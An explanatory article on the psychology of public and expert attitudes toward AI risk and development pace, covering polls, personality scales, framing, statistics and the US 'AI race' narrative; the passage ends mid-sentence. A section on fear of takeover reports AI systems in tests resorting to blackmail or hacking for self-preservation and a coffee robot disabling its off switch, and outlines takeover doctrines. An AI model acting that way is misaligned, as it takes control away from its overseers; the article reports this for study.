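# The psychology of public and expert attitudes toward AI risk and the pace of AI development

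## What is measured: risk perception, worldviews and framing

Researchers study how dangerous people think artificial intelligence (AI) is, how fast they want companies to develop it, and why they disagree. Polling organisations supply most of the evidence on the general public. Psychologists add studies of personality and belief, and some researchers run experiments, varying the description of AI and comparing the answers.

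Those answers can look inconsistent, even within one person. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If Gallup put both questions to everybody, at least 59% of respondents (80 + 79 − 100) held both views. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

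A person can call AI dangerous, want it slowed, and still want their own country to lead in it. These views can be consistent because they answer different questions. For example, someone might want every country to develop AI slowly, with their own slightly ahead.

### Likelihood, worry and pace

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, which may differ from the actual risk. Worry is a feeling about that harm. A pace preference is a view on whether AI development should speed up, continue at its current pace, slow down, pause or be banned. Two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, while one worries a great deal and the other hardly at all. A third may put it at 30% and still want development to go as fast as possible, because they expect a rival to build the same systems anyway or hope for new medicines.

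Survey questions often blur these differences. Politico's "real possibility" refers to likelihood, but so loosely that someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and "concerned" combines probability, severity and feeling. The same poll did ask separately about safety standards and about pace, with four options for what AI companies should do.

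Survey questions about pace also differ from one another. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The question asks people to judge the current speed, but not what should be done about it. A person who answers "too fast" may want a ban, a new law, or only for their employer to stop pushing chatbots on them. Gallup's question instead presents slower development as something people would have to accept in order to get safety rules. It measures their willingness to tolerate slower development, which is weaker than wanting it.

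The answer options also affect the results. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important for their country to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% chose "somewhat important", which brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. The two polls differ in date and wording, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, a journalist could write "most Americans" or "a minority of Americans" about what may be nearly the same opinions, depending on whether "somewhat important" counts as support.

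### Control of AI and control through AI

People who say they fear a loss of control may mean either of two things. Control of AI is the ability of humans to direct, correct or switch off AI systems. It fails, for example, when a system continues a task after its operators have ordered it to stop. Control through AI is the power that a state, company or person gains over others by having AI. An example is the White House's plan to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI, quoted in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) by RAND, an American research institute.

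These fears can point to opposite policies. People who think humans may be unable to control advanced AI have a reason to slow every developer, including American ones, because a system that nobody can switch off is just as dangerous if it is built in the United States, while people who think China may gain power over the United States through AI have a reason to speed up American development. Both positions appear in American politics. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes some leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and a president resisting one because China might gain an advantage.

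The second fear does not necessarily mean a wish for speed, though. Acceleration at home looks like a defence to someone who fears the power of a foreign government, but it adds to the danger if the feared power is that of the AI companies or one's own government. When the Quinnipiac poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, more chose the humans. That answer alone doesn't show what they want done, since "humans" covers foreign armies, domestic firms and common criminals.

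### The psychological scales

Whether a person fears a rival or AI itself may be related to beliefs they held long before they heard of AI. Psychologists measure such beliefs with scales, which are sets of statements that respondents rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Five terms recur in this literature.

A worldview is a general belief about how the social world works. One that psychologists often measure is the belief that the world is dangerous. In *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*, for example, Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether society has many dangerous people who "will attack someone out of pure meanness".

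Competitive-world belief is the worldview that life is a ruthless struggle in which the strong win. The same survey measured it partly by asking how much people agreed that ours is a "dog-eat-dog world where you have to be ruthless".

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for hierarchy among groups. *French Validation of the Social Dominance Orientation Scale7 (SDO7)* (Ferreira and Nugier, 2026) translates the current 16-item scale, which includes the item "Some groups of people must be kept in their place".

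Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is a preference for order, convention and obedience to authority. In *Left-wing support of authoritarian submission to protect against societal threat*, a New Zealand study, respondents rated the claim that their country "will be great if we show respect for authority and obey our leaders".

People with zero-sum beliefs think that one side's gain must be another side's loss. Davidai and Tepper (2023), in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, cite the item "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy".

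Competitive-world belief is a view of how the world is, whereas SDO is a preference about how it should be, so a person can believe that life is a ruthless competition and still deplore it. The two tend to go together, however. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* (Prusova and Gorokhova, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 among 577 Russians between competitive-world belief and the part of SDO that concerns open dominance. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The two measures therefore share a quarter of their variation (0.50 squared), which leaves many people who hold one view without the other. The second part of SDO is a subtler opposition to equality, measured with items such as "We should not push for group equality". The two parts can predict different attitudes, so a study that reports only a total score may hide which part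 is related to the attitude in question.

Zero-sum beliefs can be about life in general or about one domain, such as trade or immigration. Davidai and Tepper note that beliefs about a single domain typically change more easily than general ones. They also report that people think other countries gain at their own country's expense, but do not think their own country gains at the expense of others. These points matter for AI because someone who does not see trade or status as zero-sum may still think that a Chinese lead in AI is an American loss, and a questionnaire about life in general would not measure that belief.

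Short scales can be unreliable. Researchers use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent a scale's items are with one another. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and a common convention treats 0.7 as acceptable. Ferreira and Nugier obtained 0.87 to 0.92 for the full SDO scale in three samples. Syropoulos and colleagues had room for only four competitive-world items and obtained 0.41 in their first survey. Measurement error shrinks correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If one scale has a reliability of 0.41 and the other 0.90, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.30. A weak association between a worldview and an attitude to AI may therefore result from an unreliable scale.

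Measurement error also produces patterns that look like psychological effects. Syropoulos and colleagues surveyed the same 1,600 Americans in April 2020 and August 2021, and found that average belief in a dangerous world rose slightly while competitive-world belief did not change. People who started with high scores on either belief tended to show smaller increases than the others, and the researchers suggest that the upheavals of the period had mostly confirmed what these people already thought. That may be so, but a score that is high partly by chance tends to fall at the next measurement whatever happens in the world, and chance can strongly affect scores on scales this noisy.

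### Two kinds of framing

A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from how an issue is described or a question is worded. In equivalence framing, the wording changes but the facts stay the same. For example, an experimenter might tell half the respondents that AI has a 95% chance of staying under human control, and the other half that it has a 5% chance of escaping human control. Any difference between the two groups' answers is then due to the wording.

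In emphasis framing, the experimenter emphasizes different facts about the same issue in different versions of a question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll that asked American voters about stricter AI regulation while raising the prospect of the country losing its lead to China. Another questionnaire could ask about the same regulation but mention the prospect of losing control of AI systems instead. Both versions could be accurate. The race frame, which presents AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win, is a form of emphasis framing.

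Emphasis effects are harder to interpret. One respondent may learn something new from a question that mentions China and change their mind with good reason, while another already knew it and just briefly gives it more weight. An experiment would record the same shift in both cases. Measuring that shift requires an experiment because some respondents must answer a version without China. Most of the voters in the Change Research poll still preferred stricter rules with China in mind, but everyone saw the version that mentioned it, so we can't tell how many people the mention moved. Comparing results from different firms doesn't solve this, because the samples and dates differ as well as the wording.

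### What polls, correlations and experiments can show

A poll measures levels, meaning the share of a population that holds some view at a given time. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026 and reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1 points. Most of the difference comes from weighting and the panel's design, and it makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. The margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't cover bias from a slanted question, which a larger sample wouldn't reduce.

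RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI also rated American leadership in it as more important, after adjustment for sex, education and age. RAND infers that for many Americans the wish to lead is more about seizing the technology's opportunities. The correlation does not establish this. People who already care about national strength may follow AI more closely for that reason, or a third factor, such as an appetite for political news, may produce both the familiarity and the opinion. Adjusting for sex, education and age does not rule out either possibility.

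A randomised experiment can establish a cause, because chance alone decides who sees which version. Long and Ye (2025), in *Who values competent minds and who likes warm hearts?*, showed 437 British voters a profile of an invented parliamentary candidate, described to some as skilful and intelligent and to others in more neutral terms. The competent description raised support more among voters high in RWA than among those low in it, whereas SDO made no significant difference. The experiment could randomise the description but not the voters' authoritarianism, so the role of RWA remains an association. Participants gave their ratings in the same session, minutes after reading the profile. Framing experiments usually work this way, so they seldom show whether an effect lasts even a week.

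Whether an experiment can find an effect at all depends on its size. For two groups of n people each, a rule of thumb gives the smallest true difference that the experiment will reliably detect:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual answers from their average. "Reliably" means with 80% power at 5% significance. That is, if the true difference is d, four experiments in five will produce a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The term √(2/n) is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the difference between two averages. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short. Raising the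 success rate to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors from zero.

With 20 people per group, √(2/20) is 0.316 and d is about 0.9. This is a very large effect, since the average person in one group would score higher than about 82% of the other. With 1,000 people per group, d falls to about 0.13. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, these effects correspond to shifts of about 44 percentage points for groups of 20 and about six for groups of 1,000.

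A small experiment can miss a sizeable effect, and if it does find a significant effect, its estimate is probably too large. With 20 participants per group, only an observed difference above 0.62 standard deviations counts as significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least threefold.

The formula applies to separate groups. Surveying the same people twice takes fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison and the 2 under the root drops out. For the 1,600 people Syropoulos and colleagues followed, that gives 2.8 × √(1/1,600), or 0.07, which is the smallest change they calculated their study could detect.

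Testing who responds to a frame requires a much larger sample. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a race frame works better on people high in SDO than on people low in it, and splits each group of 1,000 into a high-SDO half and a low-SDO half. The researcher is now estimating a difference between two differences, so the standard error doubles and the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.13 to 0.25. Detecting a gap of 0.13 again would take 4,000 people per group.

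## How beliefs about dominance and control could shape views of AI

If a large survey found that people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) want faster AI development than people low in it, a psychologist could explain that result or its opposite equally easily. Most theories relevant to attitudes toward AI come from research on prejudice, negotiation or nuclear power. They yield predictions about AI only when combined with an assumption about what AI is, and data can count against that assumption only if researchers state it in advance.

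### Dangerous worlds and competitive worlds

In 2001, John Duckitt, a psychologist at the University of Auckland, proposed the dual-process model, which traces prejudice to two motives. In this model, the belief that the world is dangerous makes people want order and security, which leads them towards right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). The belief that the world is competitive makes them want their own group on top, which leads them towards social dominance orientation (SDO). Syropoulos and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 46 studies that found both links.

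If the motives behind RWA and SDO differ, the two should predict dislike of different groups. Duckitt and Sibley (2007), in *Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice*, tested this by asking 212 psychology students to rate their warmth towards 24 groups from 0 to 100. The researchers chose some groups as likely threats to order, such as terrorists and drug dealers, and others as low in status, such as psychiatric patients and housewives. A single factor of general prejudice fitted the ratings badly. Dislike of groups the researchers labelled "dangerous" was associated only with RWA, and dislike of "derogated" groups only with SDO. Dislike of "dissident" groups was associated strongly with RWA and weakly with SDO.

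The participants were young students in one city, and the study measured dislike rather than judgements of risk. The model's starting point is also less well supported than the meta-analysis suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Do conservatives believe in a dangerous world?* (2022) quotes a study of 5,461 people, mostly Americans, which found almost no association between conservatism and an improved measure of dangerous-world belief. The older scale had emphasised dangers that worry conservatives, such as social decline, over dangers that worry liberals, such as injustice. Conservatism is not the same as RWA, so the study doesn't refute the model, but part of the link between dangerous-world belief and RWA may come from similar content in the two questionnaires. Someone who thinks the world is dangerous because of reckless corporations could also be very afraid of AI and still score low on the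 older scale.

People high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) would be expected to fear AI that disrupts jobs, morals or authority, but to welcome AI that helps the authorities keep order. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research consistent with this prediction, in which authoritarianism was strongly associated with approval of AI in surveillance but only slightly with approval of AI in self-driving cars.

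### AI as a tool and AI as a rival

Applying SDO to AI requires deciding which group counts as a person's own (the in-group) and whether AI belongs to anybody.

People high in social dominance orientation (SDO) who see AI as a tool, and whose in-group is their nation, should want it quickly because it offers their nation a powerful new means of dominance. They should worry more about a foreign government getting it first than about the technology itself. People who see AI as an agent with its own goals may instead regard it as a competitor for the top position. Duckitt and Sibley argue that people high in SDO dislike groups that compete directly with their own, and that people high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) also dislike such groups because open competition threatens stability. If people see AI as this kind of competitor, both SDO and RWA should predict fear of AI and a wish to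 hold it back.

The two effects could cancel out. If SDO correlates at +0.3 with wanting faster AI development among people who hold the tool view, and at −0.3 among an equally large group who hold the agent view, the correlation across everyone surveyed would be near zero. The model would then look irrelevant even though it was right about both groups. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask people whether they see AI as a tool or an agent, and check whether the correlation with SDO changes sign between the two groups.

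The view of AI as an agent may be common. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups in Natural Language* cites research suggesting that people often treat AI as a social actor with intentions. But the paper's own analysis complicates the view of AI as a rival, because it finds that language associates AI with groups that are already dominant. People high in SDO might therefore see AI as an ally of the existing order. They might also refuse to believe that a machine could outrank them, and so look down on AI without fearing it.

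Seeing AI as a rival could also change whom people count as part of their own group. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* reports six studies with 3,312 participants. People who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups, and reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* likewise treats AI as an outgroup that can lead people to see all humans as one group. If this extends to national rivalries, people who see AI as a competitor should be more open to an agreement with China and less keen to race it. But this is an inference from prejudice to policy views, and people can feel kinship with foreigners while distrusting their governments.

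Jovančević and colleagues called the expected relation between social dominance orientation (SDO) and views of ChatGPT "somewhat unclear", though they leaned toward a negative one. Among 472 Serbians, they found that higher SDO and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) were associated with more negative attitudes in men and more positive ones in women. Neither the idea that people high in these traits see AI as a tool nor the idea that they see it as a rival predicts this difference, unless men and women see ChatGPT differently.

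AI may also strengthen people's preference for hierarchy. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China. In one, 270 people read an article about robots replacing human workers or one dismissing robots as a fad. Those who read the threatening article felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control tended to prefer hierarchy more. In another, with 400 people, the threat had no such effect on those who then wrote about a time when they had felt in control. In the last, 458 people watched videos of capable or clumsy robots, and the capable robots raised the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read that society was disordered and unprepared. The experiments concerned robots, and all the participants were Chinese. Still, if a survey finds high social dominance orientation (SDO) among people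 who fear AI, the fear could have raised their SDO. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring SDO weeks before asking about AI.

### Zero-sum belief and an AI race

The main studies of zero-sum belief are not about AI, so their implications for an AI race are conjecture.

Davidai and Tepper report that when experimenters lead people to see status as zero-sum, those people become more willing to seek it through dominance, including aggression and coercion, but no more willing to seek it in socially accepted ways. By analogy, someone who thinks that only one country can lead in AI might favour cutting off a rival's supply of chips over funding more university research at home. A survey question about the speed of American development would miss much of that preference, because a country can also get ahead by slowing its rival.

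Feeling threatened makes people more likely to think in zero-sum terms. Americans are more likely to think that China gains at America's expense than at the expense of countries they have no stake in. Davidai and Tepper also describe an experiment in which affirming America's advantage over China made Americans less likely to see the relationship as zero-sum. If the same holds for AI, telling Americans that they are far ahead should make them less eager to speed up development, and telling them that their lead is shrinking should make them more eager. But hearing that they are far ahead could also make them more eager, if they decide the lead is worth protecting.

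In 12 studies with 2,615 participants, Yang, Liu and Chen (*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs*, 2025) found that people overestimate how much others think in zero-sum terms, partly because they see others as purely self-interested. This overestimate reduced cooperation in both abstract games and more everyday situations.

Whether such a mistake could cause an AI race depends on what each side stands to gain. Take two countries that each choose to slow down or to race, and give the outcomes invented values. If both slow, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other country will slow. The expected values are:

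slowing = 4p

racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is better only if the probability p that the other country will slow is above 2/3. A government that correctly puts p at 0.8 will slow, because it can expect 3.2 from slowing and 2.8 from racing. A government that wrongly puts p at 0.5 will race, because it expects 2.5 from racing and 2.0 from slowing, and both countries may end up with 2 when they could have had 4. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p, so correcting the mistake doesn't change the decision. The finding by Yang and colleagues would therefore matter for AI only if each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone.

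Zero-sum beliefs can have the opposite effect when they concern different parties. A worker who thinks AI companies profit only at employees' expense has a reason to want development slowed, as does someone who thinks any power machines gain is power humans lose.

### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they already dislike. This is closer to the reverse of the theories above, in which people judge a threat and then decide what to do about it. In their account, individualists, who want free markets, play down technological risks because such risks invite regulation. Hierarchists, who trust officials and experts to run society, play the risks down because a warning implies that those in charge have failed. Egalitarians, who distrust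 corporations and social rank, see a dangerous technology as evidence against both.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that egalitarians will see more risk and want slower development, while individualists will see less risk and want fewer rules. Hierarchists should feel reassured as long as established institutions seem to be in charge, but a system that nobody controls would threaten the order they value. Researchers could distinguish the theory from its competitors by varying the proposed remedy for the same risk. If individualists deny AI risk because they dislike regulation, they should rate the risk higher when the remedy is private insurance than when it is a new government agency.

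Research on the environment shows a similar pattern. In *Meta-analysing the association between social dominance orientation, authoritarianism, and attitudes*, Stanley and Wilson (2019) combined 53 samples and found that people high in social dominance orientation or right-wing authoritarianism tended to be less environmentalist, to a comparable degree. The analogy with AI is imperfect because pollution often falls hardest on people with little power, whereas an AI takeover would also dispossess those at the top. A person who values hierarchy might therefore dismiss pollution but fear an AI takeover. Any effect on AI attitudes may also be modest, since critics of cultural theory, notably the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, have found that its scales explain only a small part of the variation in perceived risk.

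### Does fear of AI project human motives?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and argued that this ability does not imply a wish to rule. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans seek dominance because natural selection favoured it in social primates. AI systems have no such history, so on this view they will not want power unless people give them that motive.

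A survey could test the claim that fear of AI takeover is a projection. If it is, people who see human life as a struggle for dominance should fear AI more, because they expect it to want power. The rival reading of the dual-process model also links a competitive outlook to fear of AI, but it requires only that people see AI as a competitor, not that they expect it to want power.

The standard reply is that an AI system needs no drive to dominate, because power is useful for almost any goal. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, argues that most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant resources, including energy and computing infrastructure, and that it might eventually take these from humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody has switched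 it off. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time when left running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and disabling the switch raises it to 99%. A system whose only goal is to fetch coffee will find this option if it plans well enough, even though it has no desire to live or rule.

The reply depends on the system pursuing its goal without limits. A robot designed to accept being switched off, or to stop at an adequate solution that takes little effort, gains nothing from disabling the switch. LeCun answers that engineers can build in such limits, so the disagreement becomes whether they can do so reliably in systems far more capable than themselves. Amadori and colleagues point to tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems resorted to blackmail or hacking to preserve themselves. Those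 tests show that the behaviour can occur in systems that did not evolve as primates did, but not why it occurs. The systems might have reasoned that survival is useful, or they might have picked up the motive from the human writing they were trained on. If they picked it up from the writing, comparing them with humans would be less of a mistake than Pinker supposed.

The source of a fear does not determine whether it is correct. Someone who projects human ambition onto AI could still happen to be right about the danger, and projecting human decency onto it could leave someone wrongly reassured.

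### Three doctrines of superintelligence

Besides their general outlooks, many experts and officials hold explicit theories about what superintelligence would do. Amadori and colleagues sort these theories into three doctrines. The researchers work at Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first state or company to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of an advantage for "complete world domination". In this scenario, once AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates and a small lead becomes too large to close. The leader then develops weapons or cyberattacks that can disable its opponents' defences at little cost. Under the extinction doctrine, most of this also happens, but humans lose control of the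 system and probably die out or lose their power permanently. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of states.

People who believe superintelligence will bring dominance and people who believe it will bring extinction can agree on how soon it will arrive and how powerful it will be. They disagree about whether its makers can control it. If the winner of a race can control the system, winning is worth a great deal and there is reason to hurry, but if nobody can, winning is worth nothing and there is reason to stop. Among people who expect superintelligence soon, beliefs about controllability should therefore predict pace preferences much better than beliefs about power do. For people who hold the replacement doctrine, speed is mostly a matter of economic competition, jobs and the cost of regulation.

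Amadori and colleagues built the categories from public statements, so they cannot say how many experts hold each view. They acknowledge that many experts combine these views. For example, someone may expect the first developer to keep control and still see a substantial chance of catastrophe.

The dominance doctrine also needs several steps before it justifies a race. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims:

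- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying is the best American strategy even if rivals respond with projects of their own.

A person can accept the first three claims and reject the last, because an attempt at dominance might provoke a war or a reckless Chinese programme. Agreeing in a poll that American leadership is important is closest to accepting the second claim, and is weak evidence of accepting the others.

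If two countries' AI capabilities improve at the same exponential rate, the country that starts six months behind stays six months behind. The leader's absolute advantage grows by itself, but the ratio between their capabilities does not. For the ratio to grow too, better AI must raise the leader's rate of improvement, and the follower must be unable to copy or steal the results.

### How the race frame entered American policy

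Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors cited the same rivalry to call for more military spending on AI.

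Under President Biden, the frame supported restrictions, though mainly on China. In October 2022 the administration limited Chinese access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT's release, some officials came to think that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human tasks, might arrive suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024, the essays *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spread that idea further.

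The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race but changed what counts as winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a goal that requires market share but not superintelligence. Two people can therefore agree that America must win while one wants to deny China chips and the other wants to sell them to China. When survey respondents read the word "race", some may think of world domination and others of exports.

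Opponents of AI laws have used the frame repeatedly. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The House passed the moratorium, but it did not become law. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

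Abiri calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three premises: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that greater speed makes a country safer. Abiri challenges the first premise by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine could reply that the gap will widen once AI automates AI research. That reply does not help people who reject the prospect of superintelligence but still cite the race as a reason to deregulate.

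Commercial interest explains some of the frame's popularity, though Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. The article has a potential conflict of interest, because its publisher's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded organisations that shaped Biden's policy. It argues that Chinese policy has concentrated on spreading useful applications through the economy, and that American talk of a race could create one. None of this shows that the public has adopted the frame. Whether it has depends on how people respond to the frame, and the theories differ on who should respond most.

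### Predictions to test

| Theory and added assumption | Perceived risk from AI itself | Pace preference | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process model, AI as a national tool | Not higher with SDO | Faster with SDO | Among people with the tool view, SDO goes with wanting a slowdown |
| Dual-process model, AI as a rival | Higher with SDO and RWA | Slower with both | Among people with the agent view, SDO goes with less fear |
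| Zero-sum belief about countries | No clear prediction | Faster at home, slower for the rival | Belief that a Chinese gain is an American loss is unrelated to either preference |
| Cultural theory of risk | Higher among egalitarians, lower among individualists | Slower among egalitarians, fewer rules among individualists | Egalitarians and individualists see equal risk |
| Projection argument | Higher with competitive-world belief | Slower, if fear guides policy | People fear takeover without expecting AI to want power |
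| Dominance and extinction doctrines | Higher if people doubt that humans can control AI | Faster if they expect control, slower if they doubt it | Among people who expect superintelligence soon, beliefs about control do not predict pace |

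## Which risks the public sees in AI

Theories about dominance mostly concern the fear that machines or their owners will gain power over everyone else. When researchers give people a list of harms that AI might cause, the list also includes more ordinary ones, such as fraud, fake videos and unemployment. How the fear of losing power ranks among them depends partly on which other harms are listed and how people are asked to answer.

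### Lists of concerns

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible harms from AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), according to *Study Report* by Travis M. Respondents were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job losses, concentration of power and autonomous weapons. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, and the suffering of AI systems ranked last by a wide margin. The average answer for every other harm was at least "somewhat concerned".

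The top three harms ranked clearly above everything from fifth place down, but the sample was too small to separate many neighbouring items. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers, so someone who worries a lot about plagiarism by AI is likely to worry about autonomous weapons too. The ranking therefore describes fairly small differences on top of a general level of worry.

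A much larger survey ranked the harms differently. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to ask 51,993 Americans about 20 harms in November and December 2025. Job loss worried the most respondents (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, meaning people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). A majority said they were "not worried" about each of the other 17 harms, although every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents.

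The public appears much less worried in this survey than in Clearer Thinking's, but the two collected answers differently. Anthropic asked people to flag the harms that concerned them personally and then rate their worry. Someone who skimmed the long checklist and missed an item may well have been counted as unworried about it, whereas Clearer Thinking made everyone consider each harm. The word "personally" may also have led more people to select job loss, which they can easily imagine happening to them. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so its 64% includes many people who were only mildly worried.

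Cognitive dependency ranked second in Anthropic's survey but was not on Clearer Thinking's list. Travis M. acknowledges other omissions, including the environmental effects of data centres. The samples also differed. Clearer Thinking used paid volunteers from a recruitment platform, 74% of whom said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Anthropic's sample was far larger, but its size does not show which list measures fear better.

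Clearer Thinking also tested whether more detail would alarm people. It gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each harm and 203 a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the scale of 0 to 4 in the group that read the longer text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. calls this reassuring for survey research. But a study with groups of 200 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Also, neither group read about AI's benefits.

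### Fear of AI and fear of its owners

Clearer Thinking's list included both the fear that people will use AI to control others and the fear that people will lose control of AI. Of the items about the first fear, authoritarian control ranked third and concentration of power fifth. The items closest to the second ranked lower, with "ceding of more and more control to AIs" seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Authoritarian control was clearly ahead of both, but the difference between fifth and seventh place may mean little. The superintelligence item also mixed the two fears, because its longer description mentioned both a single person using such a system to control the world and a system that nobody could control.

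Anthropic's respondents likewise named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans misusing AI and 33% worried more about autonomous agents, even though warnings about rogue agents had recently been in the news.

A fear that comes second in such a comparison can still be strong. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since 33% worried more about autonomous agents, at least 40% of Americans (73 − 33) were concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may expect humans to cause the catastrophe, for example with a weapon that AI helped them design.

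When asked what should be done about AI, people also favor human control. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans to choose the most important focus of AI governance. Human control and supervision got 45%, and the next most popular answer, transparency, got 13%. In the United States, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. However, "human control" might mean being able to switch off a superintelligence or just having a doctor check a diagnosis, which someone could want without ever having thought about an AI takeover.

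### Weighing risks against benefits

People also hope to benefit from AI. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. To study how people combine these hopes and concerns, Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving health to determining warfare. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on four scales: how likely it was to happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100.

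The German respondents expected most of the AI developments described in the statements to happen, and disliked them. The average score was +13 for likelihood, +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. The choice of statements partly explains the negative ratings, since they included AI deciding about people's deaths. Misuse by criminals had the lowest score for overall value, and better health had the highest.

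Risk and benefit together explained over 96% of the variation in overall value. The figure follows from three correlations between the 71 statements' average scores: −0.80 between risk and value, 0.90 between benefit and value, and −0.52 between risk and benefit. For two predictors, the share of variation explained is

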